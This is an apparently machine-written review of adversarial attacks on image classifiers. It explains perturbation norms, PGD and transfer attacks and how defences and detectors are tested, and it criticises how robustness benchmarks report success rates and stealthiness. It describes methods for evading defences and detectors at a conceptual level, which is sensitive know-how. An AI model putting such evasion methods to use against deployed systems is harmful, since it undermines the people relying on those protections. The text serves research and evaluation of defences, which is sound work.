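# Testing adversarial attacks against defences and detectors: stealthiness, evasion and the limits of robustness benchmarks

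## What attacks, defences and robustness figures are

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that causes the model to give a wrong answer. The standard example involves an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat, and the classifier labels it "dog", although people still see a cat. Researchers have proposed many defences, which try to keep the classifier's answers correct, and detectors, which try to flag altered pictures so that the system can reject them. They test these by attacking them, and usually report the result as a single percentage. That percentage depends as much on the quality of the attack as on the defence.

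Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of work, traces them to studies of spam filters in the mid-2000s, when slight changes of wording could get a message past a linear classifier. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in neural networks that recognise images, and most of today's testing methods grew out of the work that followed. These attacks all target a finished model; corrupting the training data, which researchers call poisoning, is a separate subject.

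### Adversarial examples, norms and the budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. For an input x with true label y and a distance measure D, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model gives x′ a label other than y. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the original label is still correct and the model's new answer is an error. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand by the attacker.

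For images, D is nearly always one of three norms. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε.

The same change to an image can be large under one norm and small under another. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. A common L∞ budget for it is 8/255, about 0.031. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers by that amount, the L2 distance is 1.74 and the L0 distance is 1,024 pixels. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, the L2 distance is almost the same, at 1.73, but the L0 distance is 1 pixel and the L∞ distance is 1, the maximum possible. A claim of robustness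 "at ε = 0.5" therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the norm.

A perturbation limit also means little without the dataset. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 but models for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at 0.3, which is nearly ten times as much. A digit often stays legible under that much noise. Carlini and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 an L∞ change of 0.2 makes most pictures unrecognisable, and at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, which has no correct label.

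These norms poorly reflect the constraints on real attackers. Someone disguising malware does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the norms because they make robustness well defined and because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones. However, robustness to small bounded changes does not show that a model would withstand less restricted ones.

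### How an attack searches

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a maximisation:

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. For cross-entropy, the most common choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while the attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it. The changed input must stay within the ε-ball, the set of permitted inputs around x.

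Nobody can try every point in the ball, so the attacker climbs. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), and one step of it reads:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each number in the image, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attacker uses only its sign, moving every number by a fixed step α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls any number that has left the ball back into it. For example, if a value in the original image is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, it can range from 112 to 128. If it has reached 127 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. A value that began at 252 can rise only to 255, where the scale ends. All 3,072 numbers move at once, and the attacker then computes a new gradient at the changed image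 and repeats the process, often a hundred times or more and from several random starting points. The older, weaker fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is not guaranteed to find the perturbation with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This was too optimistic as a general rule. Croce and Hein traced serious failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, and some defences make the gradient less useful to an attacker (gradient masking). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

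Some attacks have no fixed budget and instead look for the nearest adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses an attack that minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where ℓ falls as the attacker's target label overtakes the other labels and the constant c weights ℓ against the distance. Such an attack should always succeed if allowed a large enough distance, so the informative result is the average or median distance it needed.

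### Defences, and what the attacker knows

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. In the notation above, it looks for the θ that minimises the average of the attacker's maximum. Purification cleans the input before classification, often by using a generative model to make it more like the training data. Randomisation makes part of the computation random, so the attacker cannot predict exactly which function will process the image. Detection adds a test that rejects suspicious inputs. Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined, some were second neural networks and others were statistical tests. A certified defence provides a proof, for each input it covers, that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of that input.

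An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which PGD requires. Black-box access varies. The attacker may see the probability of each class or only the predicted label, may have a limited number of queries, and may or may not have the training data. An attacker who cannot query the model can still use a transfer attack, which computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model and applies it unchanged to the target model. Transfer attacks work because different networks often misclassify the same altered input.

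A robustness figure depends heavily on how much access the attacker has to the model. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain why a good score against transfer attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Transfer succeeds only to the extent that the surrogate and victim resemble each other, and a model may have many adversarial examples that differ from the surrogate's.

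An attacker may know every parameter of a classifier without knowing that a detector protects it. An attack made without knowledge of the defence is oblivious, while one designed to defeat that particular defence is adaptive. Carlini and colleagues see almost no value in testing against oblivious attacks alone. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows the system. A defence may still keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this condition, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

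### Two meanings of stealthiness

Authors use "stealthy" both for attacks that people do not notice (imperceptibility) and for attacks whose altered inputs an automatic detector accepts as ordinary (detector evasion). *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied stealthiness by asking people about images, and *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) likewise uses "stealthy transfer" for attacks that combine transfer with imperceptibility. Readers cannot tell from this label whether such an attack would evade a detector.

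An attack can go unnoticed by people but not by a detector, or the reverse. Drivers can see a sticker on a road sign, but a detector tuned to faint pixel noise may miss it. Noise too faint for people to see may still leave statistical traces that a detector picks up. Carlini and Wagner made CIFAR-10 images that passed the detectors and looked the same as the originals, but they had to add detector evasion to the loss as an extra goal.

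A perturbation can stay within its size budget and still be noticeable to people. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls a limit on L∞ a "commonly-used proxy" for imperceptibility, which is hard to define formally. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* stresses that two perturbations of equal size can look quite different. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for showing adversarial images to human observers, found that fooling many models and going unnoticed by people are largely independent goals.

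### What a robustness figure counts

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change each of them. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. For example, a model might correctly classify 900 of 1,000 test images without an attack. Of those 900, one attack fools the model on 300 and a second attack with the same budget fools it on 400, including 250 that the first attack also fools it on.

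| Attack | Fooled, of 900 | Still correct, of 1,000 | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 600 | 60% | 33% |
| Second | 400 | 500 | 50% | 44% |
| Worse result per image | 450 | 450 | 45% | 50% |

The last row gives the figure to report. An attacker can try both methods on each image and keep whichever works, so together the two methods fool 300 + 400 − 250 = 450 images. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting per image in this way rather than quoting the best single attack, which here would give 50%. The first attack adds to the total only because it fools 50 images that the second does not.

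Attack success rates are hard to compare without knowing their denominators. The ASR column divides by the 900 images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Dividing the first attack's 300 successes by all 1,000 images gives 30%, and counting every image misclassified after the attack, including the 100 that were already misclassified, gives 40%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified.

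Even 45% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. An adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. A third attack can therefore lower the 45% but never raise it. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack attains. They point out that one cannot tell from a high score alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

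Certificates give a lower bound on accuracy under attack. For each wrong label, the method computes a ceiling on how far that label's score could exceed the true label's score anywhere in the ε-ball. If the ceiling is zero or less for every wrong label, no attack within the budget can succeed. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) counts the test images that pass this check, and their share is the lower bound. Because a ceiling can be higher than the true maximum, an image without a certificate may still be safe. Suppose that 380 of the 1,000 images have a certificate. The true robust accuracy then lies between 38% and 45%, and 70 images remain undecided.

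The gap between accuracy under attack and the proven lower bound can be much smaller. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST model that had been trained for provable robustness and had a reported robust accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, lowered that to 93.96%. The proven lower bound was 93.32%, so robustness remained undetermined for only 64 of the 10,000 test digits. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and in 2020 certified methods could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

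A certificate also holds only for the images tested, and only in one norm. With randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input, it holds only with high probability. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, adds that most certificates do not cover backdoors planted in a model or theft of the model.

### Who chooses the opponent

A team that proposes a defence normally also picks the attacks it reports. Had the defenders in the example run only the first attack, they would have published 60%, and the 150 images that only the second attack breaks would have counted as successes for the defence. A team that proposes an attack picks which models to test it on, and a high success rate is easy to get against an undefended classifier or a defence that others have already broken. In both cases, a weak opponent makes the results look better, even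 if the team acts in good faith. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them, and someone who has worked on a defence for months has little reason to look for that mistake.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that defence papers carry a heavier burden of proof than attack papers. One broken model under favourable conditions is enough to support an attack paper's claim that a failure exists, but no finite set of experiments can establish a defence paper's implicit claim that no attack will work. Zhang thinks this pushes researchers towards attacks. In the bibliographies of 16 review papers, he counted 644 works on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. That ratio is weak evidence because it depends on which reviews are included. One review of black-box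 attacks cites 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews of a defensive technique cite more defence papers than attack papers. Attack papers do heavily outnumber defence papers at the computer-vision conferences in the sample, though, from nearly 5 to 1 at CVPR to 17 to 1 at ECCV.

Many papers propose new attacks, but proposing an attack is not the same as re-testing someone else's defence. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones. If that is still roughly the proportion, most published robust accuracies come from attacks that the defence's designers chose to run.

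## How attack papers test perturbations against defences

Researchers who propose a new attack usually test it by transfer. They pick a surrogate and a list of victims, some defended and some not, and report an attack success rate (ASR) for each victim. The settings have stayed nearly uniform for years, down to the step size, but comparing ASRs across papers is often unsafe because many of the defences are old and researchers count successes in different ways.

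### The usual protocol

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, used settings that later papers describe as common practice. They took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences, compatible with ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes. They attacked an undefended network, such as Inception v3, with an L∞ budget of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack took ten steps of 1.6, so a pixel value changes by the full 16 only if every step moves it in the same direction. They then tested the finished images on eight defended networks, and the attack was oblivious to all of their defences.

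A budget of 16/255 is generous, since RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses 4/255 for ImageNet. This comparison does not show whether people notice changes of up to 16 levels.

Basic iterative attacks transfer badly. I-FGSM, which is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) started from the original image, fits the perturbation so closely to the surrogate that other networks often still classify the image correctly. Designers of transfer attacks therefore change the search. The momentum method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total of past gradients and moves each pixel value by the sign of that total:

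gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here μ sets how much weight earlier steps keep. The diverse inputs method (DIM) computes gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image.

Dong and colleagues added a remedy for one particular problem. Defended networks rely on different regions of an image from undefended ones, so a perturbation fitted to an undefended surrogate tends to miss. They looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. A grid of 15 by 15 shifts would need 225 gradients per step. They found, however, that the loss of an ordinary network hardly changes when the image moves by up to ten pixels, so they computed one gradient and blurred it:

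xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL)

W is a 15 by 15 grid of weights, largest at the centre, and ∗ is convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours.

With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, DIM fooled the eight defences 20% of the time on average. Adding blurring, the paper's new method, raised this to 41%. When Dong and colleagues attacked four surrogates at once, the rates rose to 62% without blurring and 82% with it. The three extra surrogates therefore added about twice as many percentage points as blurring did. The abstract reports the 82%, and a reader who compares it with another paper's single-surrogate result will credit blurring with both gains.

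### The defended victims

Dong and colleagues chose defences that earlier work had found resistant to transfer attacks, and they acknowledged that white-box attacks could already defeat these defences. In 2019 this was a sensible way to challenge that earlier finding.

Five years later, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Example Soups*, proposed averaging several adversarial versions of an image. They kept six of the eight defences, all four surrogates, the budget, the number of steps and the step size. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, changed the list of defences more but kept the budget and the ten steps. The table shows which defences each of the three papers used.

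| Defence | How it works | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Inception-type networks | Training on adversarial examples made on other models | yes | yes | no |
| HGD | A denoising network cleans the image; winner of the 2017 competition | yes | yes | yes |
| R&P | Random resizing and padding; second place | yes | yes | no |
| NIPS-r3 | Third-placed entry in the same competition | yes | yes | no |
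| JPEG compression, total variance minimisation | Compress or smooth the image | yes | no | no |
| Bit reduction | Fewer colour levels | no | yes | no |
| NRP | A second purification network | no | yes | yes |
| A single adversarially trained network | Training on adversarial examples | no | yes | yes |
| Randomised smoothing | Classifies many noisy copies | no | no | yes |
| DiffPure | A diffusion model purifies the image | no | no | yes |

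Two later papers both test against HGD, which won its competition in 2017, and neither list of defences includes the strongest models on public leaderboards, though two papers are too few to show what the whole field does. DiffPure is the most recent notable addition, and attacks designed for diffusion purification have since lowered its robustness figures.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten explanations of why adversarial examples transfer, together with the experiments that supported them. For five of the ten, the experiments included no defended models.

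### A hundred attacks under one setting

Wang and colleagues collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common settings. They sorted them into six groups by whether the attack changes the gradient, the input image, the loss, the surrogate or the number of surrogates, or trains a generator network to produce the perturbation. Most attacks used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the surrogate. They tested the attacks on seven other undefended networks, four of them vision transformers, and on the five defences in the last column above. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps and targeted attacks for 300.

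The next table gives the ASR, in per cent, of six untargeted attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. "AT" is the adversarially trained network.

| Attack | VGG-16 (undefended) | ViT (undefended) | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Smoothing | AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 | 26.2 | 39.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 31.9 | 47.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 | 30.5 | 41.9 |
| GRA | 84.6 | 46.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 41.3 | 43.1 | 49.7 |
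| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 69.4 | 60.9 |
| DRA | 96.8 | 75.3 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 70.8 |

VMI-FGSM and GRA correct each gradient with gradients from nearby points, and MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high all around the adversarial example. OPS applies random transformations and noise, while DRA retrains the surrogate before attacking it.

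The attack success rate against HGD rises from 5.9% with I-FGSM to 73.6% with GRA, but against the adversarially trained network it rises only from 39.7% to 49.7%. Testing on HGD alone would therefore overstate how much GRA improves on I-FGSM against defences in general. OPS and DRA achieve higher success rates against the adversarially trained network, so its resistance to the other four attacks was partly due to the weakness of those attacks.

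Wang and colleagues average each attack's results over all thirteen columns, including ResNet-50, the surrogate to which the attack has white-box access. I-FGSM fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, and including that column raises its average from 21.7% to 27.7%.

Targeted attacks barely affect the stronger defences, with one reported exception. L2T, the best targeted attack on undefended models, makes HGD output the chosen label on 86.8% of images, but its success rate is only 0.2% on the adversarially trained network, 0.0% on randomised smoothing and 2.9% on DiffPure. No other targeted attack does much better on those three except OPS, for which Wang and colleagues report 45.2%, 36.3% and 39.1%. These figures are strange because OPS reaches only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, and their text describes all targeted attacks as having limited effect on defences. The OPS results need an independent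 check before anyone relies on them.

### Errors made before the attack

Wang and colleagues define ASR as the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies, including those it would have got wrong anyway. Suppose a victim has 65% clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, and a paper reports an ASR of 40%. The victim still gets 60% right, so the attack cost it 5 points. If the attack happened to correct none of the victim's earlier mistakes, it fooled 5 of every 65 images that the victim had right, or 7.7%. With e for the clean error, the general conversion is:

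share of correct images lost = (ASR − e) / (1 − e)

The adversarially trained column very probably has this problem. ADA, which trains a generator, scores 1.4% on HGD and 38.4% on the adversarially trained network. An attack too weak to disturb HGD is unlikely to break more than a third of the images on a network trained to resist attacks. Other weak attacks also score close to 40% in that column, whatever their method. Targeted attacks, apart from OPS, score almost nothing there, as expected if most of the 40% consists of ordinary mistakes, which seldom match the attacker's chosen label.

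Attacks rarely correct a network's existing errors, so the lowest ASR in a column is roughly the most that network's clean error could be. If the adversarially trained network's clean error is about 38%, I-FGSM fooled it on about 3% of the images it had classified correctly, GRA on about 19% and DRA on about 53%. These figures are estimates from the pattern of results, and the network's measured clean error should replace the assumed 38%.

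The raw I-FGSM figures make the adversarially trained network look nearly seven times as vulnerable as HGD, but after correction it looks slightly less vulnerable. The improvement from I-FGSM to GRA, which looked like a rise of one quarter, becomes a rise from 3% to 19%. The randomised smoothing figures probably contain the same kind of error, because they never fall below about 26% in the untargeted tests.

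Dong and colleagues also count every misclassified image, but their lowest figure on HGD is 2.1%, so clean error can contribute little there. Yang and colleagues select images that are already correctly classified, which rules out clean error only if every victim model classifies them correctly. Djilani and colleagues count changed predictions, whether or not the original prediction was right.

The definition of ASR can affect the reported figure more than the choice of attack does. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, leaves one adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of 34.96% at 4/255. Wang and colleagues' formula would give an ASR of 65%, but Djilani and colleagues report 43.84% for the same attack on the same model. A paper can avoid this confusion by reporting each victim model's clean accuracy beside its ASR, or by attacking only the images that the model classifies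 correctly.

### Baselines, computing time and image files

A new attack looks strong when researchers compare it with weak earlier attacks. In the benchmark, VMI-FGSM averages 52.7% over all columns. Wang and colleagues list 21 gradient-based attacks after it, and ten of them score lower. They also found that some researchers had compared their own attacks, which transform the input image, with attacks that only change the gradient. Attacks that transform the image often score higher anyway, so a higher score in that comparison is little evidence that a new attack is strong.

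A baseline attack can also lose because it has less information. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") and found that some authors had compared their attack with earlier ones designed for an attacker who knows less. When Suya and colleagues gave one of these older attacks access to surrogate models too, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

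Differences in computation also confound comparisons between attacks, including those in the benchmark. Ten steps of MI-FGSM need 10 model calls per image. In the configuration that Djilani and colleagues used, ten steps of VMI-FGSM need 60, because each step samples five neighbouring points, and Admix, which mixes in other images, needs 150. Their results allow a rough check of the effect. On an undefended ResNet-50 at 16/255, VMI-FGSM reached 94.8% and MI-FGSM 88.8% with ten steps each. With 50 steps, which is still fewer model calls than VMI-FGSM used, MI-FGSM reached 93.8%, so most of the six-point advantage came from extra computation. Some of the ten attacks that scored below VMI-FGSM in the benchmark may also have done so because they used less computation.

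Suya and colleagues criticise the habit of giving every attack the same number of iterations, since an attacker cares about what succeeds within the available time. When they equalised running time, some attacks with faster iterations could complete more of them and succeeded more often. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation each attack uses.

The weights of victim models also go out of date. Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks, has released new ResNet weights that were trained with stronger data augmentation and are somewhat more robust. Attacks tested on the old weights therefore face an easier target under the same model name. Wang and colleagues recommend loading the library's current default weights.

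Finally, many authors test perturbations that a standard image file cannot store exactly. Pixel values are floating-point numbers during the attack, but the file stores whole numbers. If seven of the ten steps of 1.6 raise a value and three lower it, the net change is 6.4, which is saved as 6. Rounding is probably minor at a budget of 16, but at a budget of 4 an error of half a level is an eighth of the budget. An attacker has to save an image before sending it to someone else's system, so Wang and colleagues ask authors to save adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them. The choice of format matters because JPEG compression is itself one of the eight defences on the 2019 list.

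### Black-box attacks against leading defences

Djilani and colleagues attacked models from RobustBench instead of the usual victims, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 instead of the usual one. They began by attacking two versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one adversarially trained, on 5,000 ImageNet images. The surrogates were undefended. They ran both transfer attacks and attacks that query the victim, some of which also use surrogates.

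Success rates were much lower on the adversarially trained network than on the undefended one. LGV, a transfer attack that collects many versions of the surrogate during extra training, fooled the undefended network on about 90% of images and the adversarially trained one on less than 3%. TREMBA, which combines a surrogate-trained generator with queries, fell from 89.6% to 3.6%. Square, which needs no surrogate, was the most successful attack on the adversarially trained network, though it still fell from 79% to 16%. It changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. A larger perturbation budget helped only moderately. At 16/255, the budget of the usual protocol, transfer attacks succeeded between 10% and 18% of the time on the adversarially trained network.

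Attacks succeeded even less often against the strongest models on the leaderboard. On Swin-L, a large vision transformer adversarially trained with extensive data augmentation, every transfer attack succeeded less than 1.2% of the time at 4/255, and Square reached 8.7%. However, several transfer attacks fooled the second-ranked defence, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, more often than they fooled a plain adversarially trained ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network causes this weakness because it resembles the attackers' surrogates.

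Giving the attacker a robust surrogate raised success rates against Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.2% for GHOST, which attacks randomly altered versions of the surrogate, and from 1.3% to 12.6% for BASES, which uses queries to reweight a group of surrogates. Against an undefended victim, the same change lowered success rates by about 35 percentage points on average. This appears to be because the gradients of robust networks are more similar in direction to each other than to those of ordinary networks, even across very different architectures.

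This is a serious problem for the usual protocol, which uses one undefended surrogate for every victim. An attacker who suspects that the victim is adversarially trained would choose a different surrogate, and public leaderboards list many. DRA retrains its surrogate, which may explain its high score on the adversarially trained network in the benchmark, although that experiment did not isolate the cause.

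### What a failed transfer leaves open

Transfer tests are useful because they model the situation of some attackers, who have no access to the victim. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to get past a company's classifier but cannot send the classifier trial files. Transfer tests are also convenient, because the tester can compute one set of images and try it on any number of victims, including systems whose gradients are unavailable.

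Even so, the usual test gives this attacker an unrealistic advantage, because the surrogate and the victims are trained on the same data. Suya and colleagues note that this is the most heavily studied setting for attackers who cannot query the victim, and they cite work in which attacks succeeded significantly less often when the training data did not overlap. They think the most relevant case in practice may be an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the victim's, but none of the 164 attacks assumes this.

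Commercial services often return confidence scores for only the few likeliest labels, yet only one query attack in the survey was built for that setting. Suya and colleagues adapted Square to it, and their version easily beat that attack but mostly lost to SignFlip, which sees only the predicted label. The adapted Square had more information than SignFlip but evidently didn't use it well, so its success rate is weak evidence of how safe such services are.

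A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a successful one is of vulnerability. Djilani and colleagues ran ten transfer attacks on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and each succeeded on less than 3% of images. AutoAttack, with white-box access and the same budget, succeeded on 43.84%. Even if no two transfer attacks had fooled the model on the same image, the ten together would have reached only 20%. At least a further 23% of the images therefore had adversarial examples that none of the transfer attacks found.

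Transfer attacks can rank defences in the wrong order. Djilani and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18, a smaller model that its designers had adversarially trained in the same way as the ResNet-50. AutoAttack broke the ResNet-18 on 50.53% of images, more often than it broke the ResNet-50. But all ten transfer attacks succeeded less often on the ResNet-18, which would make it look safer. The surrogate in most of these tests was a wide ResNet with 50 layers, so it may have resembled the ResNet-50 more closely. At 16/255, eight of the ten transfer attacks ranked the two models in the same order as AutoAttack.

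## Measuring whether people notice a perturbation

Transfer tests usually give every attack the same L∞ budget, 16/255, and treat all perturbations within it as equally hard to notice. That budget does not limit how many pixel values change or what pattern the changes form, and both affect whether people notice the perturbation.

### One budget, many perturbations

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every one of them by 16/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 24.3. If the attacker changes only 1% of them by that amount, the L∞ norm is the same but the L2 norm falls to about 2.4.

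The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) registers this difference. It expresses the mean squared change (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and a higher score means a smaller change. For values between 0 and 1:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

The first image scores about 24 dB and the second about 44 dB.

Real attacks also differ in how much of the budget they use. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) and 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs at 16/255. PGD averaged 28.1 dB, a typical change of about 10 levels on the 0–255 scale. The momentum method, MI-FGSM, averaged 24.9 dB, or nearly 15 levels. CDA, which trains a generator network, averaged 24.2 dB. That is almost the lowest score the budget allows, so CDA must change nearly every value by nearly the full 16 levels.

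An attack can also become less visible without a change to its budget. Yang and colleagues average several adversarial versions of an image and report better stealthiness as a by-product, because averaging reduces the variance of the perturbation. If six of ten versions raise a pixel value by 16 and the other four lower it by 16, the average is only 3.2 above the original.

### What the automatic scores compare

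PSNR ignores the pattern of the changes. Brightening a whole photograph by 16 levels gives the same PSNR, 24 dB, as randomly raising or lowering each value by 16, although the first looks like a slightly longer exposure and the second looks like grain.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images patch by patch:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2σₓₓ′ + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂))

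Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the original and altered patch, σ² and σ′² are their variances, σₓₓ′ is their covariance, and the small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Grain lowers the score because it lowers the covariance relative to the variances, but smooth changes that people may still see lower it less. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, RFA, an attack that uses an adversarially trained surrogate, had the second-worst PSNR but the best SSIM (0.751, against 0.714 for PGD). They suggest that RFA's smooth perturbations leave the image's structure largely intact.

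LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a pretrained neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, so a lower score means greater similarity. It can respond to textures and edges that pixel formulas miss, but it depends on what the network has learned. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, by Dai, Zhang and colleagues, cites work that attacks LPIPS directly. If the attacker optimised the image for a low LPIPS score, that score is weak evidence that people won't notice the perturbation.

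PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all need the original image, which someone who sees an altered photograph rarely has. No-reference scores use the altered image alone. NIQE, for example, measures how far the image's local statistics depart from those of ordinary photographs, and a lower score is better. It cannot detect whether an attacker has replaced one plausible colour with another. In the tests by Dai and colleagues at 16/255, the strong transfer attack OPS had a better NIQE score than PGD, 6.75 against 8.29, but a much worse LPIPS score, 0.293 against 0.155.

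The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It summarises the features that an Inception v3 network extracts from each set by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

FID would be zero if an attack returned the same photographs in a different order, so it cannot show whether any particular image looks altered. It is also computed from the features of Inception v3, a classifier, and adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb classifiers. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the diverse inputs method (DIM) nearly matched PGD on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but its FID was 66.1 against 33.8 for PGD. DIM also fooled Inception v3 on 69.8% of images, against 43.6% for PGD. Its higher FID may partly reflect that success rather than anything people can see.

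### Visibility at a fixed budget

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks with PGD at 16/255, using five measures: PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and colour difference (ΔE). Nearly all the attacks scored worse than PGD on these measures, and the main exception was RFA's SSIM. Attacks that train a generator were among the most transferable and the most visible. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealthiness may be at odds with transferability, and that researchers should not rely on an L∞ limit alone.

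Some attacks differ very little from PGD on per-image scores. DIM's PSNR was 28.0 dB against PGD's 28.1, and its LPIPS was 0.176 against 0.175. Yet DIM fooled DenseNet-121, an undefended network, on 99.0% of images, against 79.6% for PGD. Even at a fixed budget, an attack can gain a lot of transferability with almost no change in its per-image scores. CDA's FID of 1,098.6 at 16/255 needs checking, because its FID is only 75.6 at 8/255 and no other attack exceeds 231.

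Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to judge 3,000 pairs of adversarial images, made from ten photographs. For each pair, the students chose the image of higher visual quality or called the two similar. They ranked the generator attacks lowest, which agrees with the automatic scores. But they compared altered images only with each other, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have noticed that a single image had been altered.

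In another experiment, a network had to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. This does not measure whether people notice the perturbations. Because every image was adversarial, it also does not measure whether a detector can separate altered images from ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a further aspect of stealthiness.

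### Comparing attacks at equal success

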